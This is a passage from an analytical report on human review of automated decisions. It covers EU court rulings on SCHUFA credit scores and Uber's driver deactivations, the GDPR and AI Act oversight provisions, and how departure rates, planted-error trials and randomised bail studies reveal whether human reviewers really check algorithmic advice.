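|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Above the cut-off | 800 | 160 | 640 |

If a score above the cut-off counts as advice to lend, then

overall departure rate = (10 + 160) ÷ 1,000 = 17 per cent

departure rate for low scores = 10 ÷ 200 = 5 per cent

The overall rate is about the same as that of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who clearly did not defer to their tool in every case. But this lender nearly always refuses applicants with low scores, while those with good scores must still pass other checks. Only the 5 per cent figure corresponds to the finding in SCHUFA.

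Even that rate does not prove that the score determines the bank's refusals. Suppose another lender also refuses 190 of its 200 low scorers, but refuses 760 of its 800 high scorers too. Its departure rate for low scores is also 5 per cent, yet the score makes no difference, because the lender refuses 95 per cent of all applicants. The bank may also have refused low scorers anyway because of small incomes or existing debts. A claimant would need to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as economists have done with risk scores in courts. A written lending rule requiring staff to refuse anyone below a certain score would be better evidence than any of these rates.

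An applicant usually has only a refusal letter, while the bank and the agency have the records. The judgment helps applicants a little, because it treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it and repeats the GDPR's general rule that an organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance. How much evidence a judge will require from the company still depends partly on national procedure, which decided an earlier dispute between Uber and its drivers.

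### What Uber's reviewers did

Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software, ERAF, used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Two employees of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's signal, and both had to agree.

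In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber said that its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or numbers of drivers whom the team had contacted between a temporary block and the decision on whether to make it permanent. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers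 advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said that a personal interview had taken place before the account was closed, and the driver did not dispute this. The judges considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Contact with the driver is an imperfect test, because an interview can be a formality before a decision that nobody will change, and a careful employee can clear a driver by studying the trip records without phoning anyone. The test is still practical because drivers know whether anybody called them and can testify to it, but they cannot know how often the team disagreed with ERAF.

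Uber could have supplied its departure rate, meaning how often its team overruled the software, if it kept the records. If the team had cleared 150 of every 1,000 drivers the software flagged, the review would have been hard to call symbolic. If it had cleared only two, the judges would still have had to find out whether the software was nearly always right. A departure rate therefore helps a company show that review was real more than it helps a claimant show that it wasn't. The two 2023 rulings came close to using such a rate. The SCHUFA judges relied on "almost all cases" without giving a number, and the Amsterdam judges noted that numbers were missing.

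### The right to an explanation after Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam judges ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of trips, according to WageIndicator. Uber and Ola both argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help cheats. The judges held that withholding everything was disproportionate, and that the companies had to disclose the factors and their weights at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. In October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber for failing to comply, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions.

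However, the judges limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a human formally decides but an algorithm has played a crucial part. He prefers the wider reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. Eight months later, the SCHUFA ruling covered some of these cases. If the output itself counts as the decision, the right to an explanation still applies when a person signs off afterwards.

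### A fine for having no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers. The fine concerned temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent deactivation for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence" of human intervention.

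That description does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, the kind of decision the Kraków team handled, so the regulator did not have to judge whether human review was genuine. It treated the temporary block as a decision in its own right, because a blocked driver cannot earn through the app. Like the credit score, the block affected the person before the final decision was made.

Uber has appealed (Engadget, *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers*). The company denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation and says that it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Newsbeast, *Ολλανδία*, in Greek). It also says that people are now involved in such decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). If so, a future case would again raise the harder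 question of what those people do.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the human's position in advance. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The people who do so must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
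- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt or stop it.

The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and systems that make or influence decisions to end a working relationship. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain significant decisions, even when a human made them. This partly answers Metikoš's objection, which he wrote when the Act was still a proposal and had no such right.

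These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 also covers fewer systems than Article 22. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging, and it might not cover Uber's ERAF. Article 22 applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not it counts as AI.

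### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the same package of reforms, though in a separate bill. The new wording would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A bank could then automate its loan decisions openly and would have less reason to employ token reviewers. Customers would keep the right to ask for a human afterwards, but they would have to know about it and use it. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide when a human's involvement is real. The change would help banks more than credit agencies, which usually have no contract with the applicant.

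The United Kingdom has already rewritten its version of the GDPR rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Anyone assessing whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must now consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This brings UK law closer to SCHUFA, where the question was how much the output contributed to the decision. The UK regulator's draft guidance adds that the reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome.

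In 2025 the Dutch regulator consulted on its guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers reviewers' formal powers and their working conditions, such as time pressure and how the screen presents the result. A regulator can inspect these conditions without knowing which decisions were wrong.

### Testing what people did or prescribing what they can do

The Amsterdam judges tested what the humans had done, looking past job titles and written procedures. This approach can expose a review that exists only on paper, but it usually comes after the harm, and the company holds most of the evidence. A company can also prepare for the test without making better decisions. If judges look for contact with drivers, it can add a scripted call before each deactivation. If they look for departures from the system's advice, it can tell reviewers to reverse a few cases a month. Asking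 people directly how much the advice influenced them is no more reliable, as the Wisconsin judge's answer about the COMPAS score in *Loomis* showed.

Article 14 prescribes what people must be able to do, and it applies before anyone is harmed. A regulator can check compliance by looking at the software and at the staff's training and instructions. An aged-care rule like Australia's, which forbids assessors to change the funding level, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 if the tool were a high-risk AI system. The objection is that people may never use a power they have, as with the Polish clerks who could change a profile but almost never did. Teaching people about automation bias also has limited effect, since explaining it to Skitka's students reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

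Some laws make it safer for people to override automated decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. It also protects the people who oversee these systems from dismissal or other punishment for doing that work, including overriding an automated decision. Such a rule could have helped a care coordinator who faced dismissal for missing naviHealth's target. California's requirement that a physician make the insurer's decision includes no comparable protection.

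The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. It doesn't expressly require the logs to include both the system's proposal and the person's decision. Without both entries, a court examining the person's conduct will have to rely on the kind of evidence the Amsterdam judges used, such as whether anybody telephoned the driver.

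## What departure rates reveal: the cases compared

Few of the organisations discussed so far have published a departure rate, and fewer still have published how often the advice was wrong. The table adds a case to those already described, a randomised trial of the bail tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

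| Case | Who formally decided | Could that person depart? | Departure rate | Evidence for the rate | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, automated phase | Department's secretary, through software | No | None | Royal Commission | Averaging alone could not prove a debt |
| Australian aged-care tool | Delegate | Not on home-support levels | None published | Official papers, Senate evidence | Unknown |
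| COMPAS at sentencing | Judge | Yes | None, as it recommends no sentence | Court records | Police rearrested 61% of those rated likely to reoffend |
| Mid-Atlantic bail tool | Judge | Yes | 18% | 37,855 court cases | Better than 90% of judges at equal release rates |
| Dane County bail tool | Judge | Yes | 24.5% | Randomised trial | Worse than the judge on two of three outcomes |
| Polish profiling | Clerk | Yes | About 0.6% | Reported administrative figure | Unsound formula, error share unknown |
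| RisCanvi | Prison administration | Yes | 5% or less | An official's estimate | Outcomes contradicted 41% of ratings |
| VioGén | Police officer | Upwards only | About 5% | A 2014 study | 14% of women rated low risk reported further harm |
| Lavender | Commander, after an analyst | Yes under the rules | Unknown | Anonymous officers, army statements | 90% in one sample, by a loose standard |
| Cigna's PxDx | Medical director | Yes | Unpublished | Company spreadsheets | Unknown |
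| nH Predict | Medical director | Yes, but staff had a target | Unpublished | Lawsuits, press reports | Unknown |
| Drug interaction alerts | Doctor | Usually | About 80% of alerts | 44 studies | Evaluators approved 0–95% of overrides |
| Mammography experiment | Radiologist | Yes | At least 20–24% | Planted errors | 24% wrong by design |
| Claude Code prompts | User | Yes | 3–7% | Company figures | Share of harmful requests unknown |
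| SCHUFA score | Lender | Yes | No figure, but refusal of low scorers "in almost all cases" | A court's finding | Not examined |
| Uber's fraud checks | Two employees | Yes on paper | None given | Uber's statements in court | Unknown |

Half of the 16 rows have no rate. In four of these cases the organisation has not released the figures.

The accuracy column mixes measures that cannot be compared. For risk scores, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend higher than one who does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC does not give the share of wrong advice, because that share depends on where an agency draws the line between high and low risk.

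### Three offices with the same rate

Three hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and staff in each depart from the software's advice in 20 of them (2 per cent).

| Office | Wrong advice | Errors corrected | Right advice spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Departure rates alone would not distinguish the three offices. Office A's staff are right whenever they object but miss four errors in five. Office B would have fewer errors if it accepted every proposal without review, 100 instead of 116. Office C's staff find every error.

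Every departure either corrects an error or spoils a right answer, so

errors left = wrong advice + departures − 2 × corrections

For Office B that is 100 + 20 − 4 = 116. By this formula, departures reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are corrections. The lay people who questioned a language model in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues departed from its answers about 175 times and were right in 72, or 41 per cent, so their departures added errors. In the Harvard-linked primary-care practices, reviewers judged 68 per cent of the sampled overrides of drug alerts appropriate, so those doctors probably made fewer errors than if they had obeyed every alert. But the formula treats all errors as equal. A doctor who is right in 68 overrides out of 100 may still do more harm than good if the other 32 are dangerous.

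The departure rate also limits how much people can have changed the number of errors. If staff depart from the advice 20 times, they can remove at most 20 errors or add at most 20, so an office with 100 pieces of wrong advice ends up with between 80 and 120 errors. Clerks in the Polish labour offices departed from the software's profiles in 0.6 per cent of cases, so the error rate of their final decisions was within 0.6 percentage points of the software's. How careful the clerks were therefore made almost no difference to the overall quality of the profiles, which depended on the formula.

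### The errors that must have passed

If an agency knows how often its advice is wrong, it can work out the least number of errors that reached the public. Let e be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong and d the share in which people depart from it. Every correction is a departure, so corrections cannot make up more than d of all cases. Therefore

errors that passed ≥ e − d

If the advice is wrong in 10 per cent of cases (e) and people depart from it in 2 per cent (d), at least 8 per cent of all cases are errors that nobody corrected. When people depart more often than the advice is wrong, the formula gives a negative number and sets no minimum for uncorrected errors.

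RisCanvi has figures for both. Outcomes contradicted 408 of every 1,000 ratings in the data behind the 2014 report, and by an official's estimate staff change at most 50 ratings in 1,000:

40.8% − 5% = 35.8%

At least 358 ratings in 1,000 therefore went through although the inmate's later conduct contradicted them. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The official's estimate, which he gave years later, also holds for the older version of the tool.
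- The 408 ratings are the program's own, from before staff changed any of them.
- A rating was wrong if a person rated medium or high did not reoffend, or a person rated low did.

The last of these makes the figure a poor basis for criticising staff, who could not know which inmates would reoffend. The bound is more useful where the right answer already exists when the person decides.

The experiment in *EduPanel* (2026) allows a check of the bound against the truth. Education experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the planted errors and to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. The paper counts 312 individual judgements on planted errors and 960 on correct output. On that mix, the experts objected about 233 times (137 times to errors and 96 times to correct ratings). The bound gives

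312 − 233 = 79 errors missed, at least

The reviewers missed about 175 errors, 96 more than the bound implies. The bound treats every departure as a correction, so the gap equals the number of mistaken objections. It therefore makes reviewers look better than they are whenever some of their objections are mistaken.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes a similar check. Its authors compare the override rate with the machine's measured error rate and write that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That is too strong for small numbers. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an operator who has seen 500 of them has a 61 per cent chance of having met no error at all:

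0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

After 5,000 cases the chance is below 1 per cent, so the suspicion becomes reasonable. Even then, the operator may have checked every case but lacked the knowledge to find the error.

### What to measure besides the rate

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good. It recommends considering the rate together with reviewers' stated reasons, the time they took and a close review of individual cases. Some of this additional evidence is much more informative than the rest.

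The Dane County trial has an independent baseline, the most valuable kind, because it randomly determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation at each first hearing. Judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without requiring them to deposit money.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
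| Tool recommended bail, judge gave a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

A court with an ordinary log would know only that the judge agreed with the tool in three out of four cases. The trial shows that the judge would have agreed in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation, so seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the tool followed it 70 per cent of the time, but in this table 70 per cent is the agreement rate for cases in which the judge did not see it.

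Random assignment also partly solves a harder problem, which is that nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 1,000 people, 800 of whom would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Of those 800, the judge gives a signature bond to 620 when shown the tool and 600 when not, so 180 people in one group and 200 in the other get cash bail needlessly. If 700 people in each group would stay out of trouble instead of 800, the difference would still be 20. Random assignment makes this unknown number about the same in both groups, so researchers can compare the judge's errors with and without the tool even though they can't count the errors in either group.

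Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not change the judge's overall error rate. Because the tool decided no cases by itself, they could only estimate a range for how well it would have done alone. For missed court dates and new violent crime, it would have done significantly worse than the judge. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

The difference from the mid-Atlantic study, in which the algorithm beat 90 per cent of the judges, may come partly from how each study made its comparison. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as given. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. A tool can rank people well and still give bad advice if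 its cut-off is too strict. The tools, places and judges also differed.

Workplaces can get a baseline more easily by having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's. With a baseline, researchers can also attribute errors to the advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of their errors with AI assistance. This figure covers only the errors that remained, so the AI could still have prevented more errors than it caused.

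Planted errors come next. They give a catch rate, though from partly artificial cases, and can also show whether people act on the errors they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a faulty AI rating without changing their own, which a log of only changed decisions would not show.

Comparisons around a cut-off rank below tests with planted errors because they measure only how much the advice changes people's decisions, not whether it improves them. They cost little, since an agency can run them on its ordinary records.

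The outcomes of departures show whether people were right to disagree with the algorithm, but outcomes usually aren't visible for people in jail. To learn from the visible ones, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the information the bail algorithm had. High-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, so the other facts they used must have been valuable, while low-skill judges did worse, so whatever else they considered added noise.

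The same paper cites mixed evidence from outside the courts. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, were not justified by differences in how patients would respond to treatment. However, Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

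The direction of departures shows who is harmed by them. In Dane County, the tool's advice was harsher in about 70 per cent of disagreements. In Kentucky, where judges set aside lenient advice more often for Black defendants, the tool did not increase releases overall, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Virginia, judges' leniency towards young defendants reduced some of the tool's benefits as well as its harms. The same paper notes that some judges do not engage with a tool at all. A judge who never read the score may be counted as having disagreed with it.

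Time spent on each case is the weakest evidence to add to a departure rate, but it is often the easiest to obtain. It can't prove that a review was proper, though a very short time can show that it wasn't. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds a claim, which rules out a proper review for almost all the denials they signed.

### Why people rarely depart

A low departure rate may mean only that the advice is good, as in Office C. When good advice doesn't fully explain the rate, the cases suggest several other causes, which often occur together.

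| Cause | Where it appeared | How an investigator could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Aged-care funding levels; lowering a VioGén level | Read the rules, then ask staff what they would have decided |
| Effort | Polish clerks, Spanish police | Remove the extra work in some offices and compare the rates |
| Volume | Cigna's doctors, Lavender's reviewers, users of AI agents | Compare busy and quiet periods |
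| Targets | naviHealth's care coordinators | Compare decisions before and after the target |
| Missing information | Lavender's check by voice, hurried VioGén interviews | Give some reviewers the full file |
| Blame | Polish clerks, Kentucky judges | Vary who has to justify the decision |

These causes need different remedies. Effort, targets and blame make people reluctant to object to results they already doubt, and easier override forms or protection from dismissal would bring those objections out. Missing information leaves people with no sound reason to object. If the army had made it easier to reject a target but still had its officers check only whether the voice was male, they could have rejected more names, but largely by guesswork.

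High volume pushes people towards the quickest response. For an insurance doctor, that is approving the system's recommendation, but for a doctor facing a drug alert, it is dismissing the alert. The same pressure can therefore produce a departure rate near zero in the first setting and near 80 per cent in the second.

Staff sometimes correct an algorithm even when overriding it takes extra work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) discusses a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child abuse and neglect. The county is among his examples of places that have required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, yet an evaluation found that its staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

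A ban on departures is the easiest cause to prove because it is usually in writing. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, quoted in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

### Does a human signature excuse a bad tool?

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that the usual legal remedy, requiring human oversight, makes matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for such oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated. Others leave the final decision to the official's discretion, or require "meaningful" oversight, usually without a testable definition.

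Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not improve much with explanations or training. He says the policies still make the tools acceptable, because officials who would hesitate to adopt a flawed algorithm feel safe once a person signs each decision, and critics have less to object to. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics attacked it. Green concludes that if a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

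The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city and Recchia's participants support the first step, because both groups departed often and generally did worse than the advice alone would have. These cases are strong evidence against the guidance Green criticises, which treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. A regulator who applied it would approve of the low-skill judges, who overrode the algorithm as often as the high-skill ones.

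Neither case supports the second step, because the advice was better than the people's own judgment. Letting the judges decide reduced the benefit of a fairly good tool rather than excusing a bad one. Green allows for this in principle, since he thinks too much human involvement can lower the quality of decisions that need little discretion when the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He also cites critics who consider bail algorithms unjust however accurate they are, and better overrides would not meet their objection.

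The Dane County case is evidence against the first step. The judge departed from a quarter of the recommendations and, by Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure, did better than the tool would have alone. Green wrote before that analysis appeared. Much of the evidence he cites on judges concerns higher detention rates and wider racial gaps, which are serious harms but not the same as more errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available studies that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, though those studies cover few tools and mostly American courts.

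The second step fits the cases with few departures better. In Poland, an unsound formula sorted people into groups while a clerk remained formally responsible. UnitedHealth told its members that clinical staff and physicians would decide, and the Israeli military answers criticism of Lavender by listing the people who must approve a strike. In these examples, organisations use human approval as a defence. Showing that such approval led an organisation to adopt a bad tool would require evidence that it would otherwise have rejected the tool. In the Robodebt case, the government adopted a flawed system largely because the system removed the staff, so this can't be assumed.

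Green would require an agency to justify the tool itself before using it, publish evidence that any proposed oversight works, and obtain approval through public review. That would have been a demanding test for the Australian health department, whose consultants had stressed the value of keeping a human decision-maker. An agency can't observe how staff oversee a tool they have not yet used, so a trial with planted errors is probably the only practical source of such evidence before launch. The trial would also need to count decisions that staff made worse, because *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight as also reducing the risks that human intervention introduces.

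### When the nearest person takes the blame

Green also objects that oversight moves responsibility from the people who choose a system to those who operate it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

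One of her main cases is a departure that ended in a meltdown. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The automatic safety system started the emergency pumps, but the operators believed there was too much water and shut them off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the operators had no instrument that directly showed the water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored trouble with the plant's filters. Shutting off the pumps was a mistake, but people other than the operators had largely caused it.

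Operators can also take the blame for failing to depart from a system's output. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and public attention soon turned to the safety driver, who faced possible criminal charges. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The department later disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, a detective who judged every match correctly would reject 24 out of 25.

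The judges who departed often and did worse do not fit this pattern. They had far more control than a plant operator, and no one in particular blamed them for the errors that harmed defendants, because those errors were invisible until economists estimated them.

Front-line staff did not end up with the blame in the larger cases either. Investigators made corruption findings against two senior Robodebt officials, a Spanish court held the state responsible for a failed risk assessment, and patients sued the insurers rather than their doctors. Elish explains this pattern with her own counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to take the blame mainly after a sudden, highly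 publicised accident. Robodebt and the insurance denials instead involved thousands of small decisions that came to light slowly.

Following the software can also be safer for the person deciding. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation protected Kentucky's judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A judge who released someone against the tool's advice would have lacked that protection. If both accounts are right, the safest course for the person who signs the decision is usually to agree with the software, whether or not it is accurate. Legal protection for people who override the software, such as the EU now requires for those who oversee platform workers, would remove the threat of dismissal but not the public blame that follows an accident.
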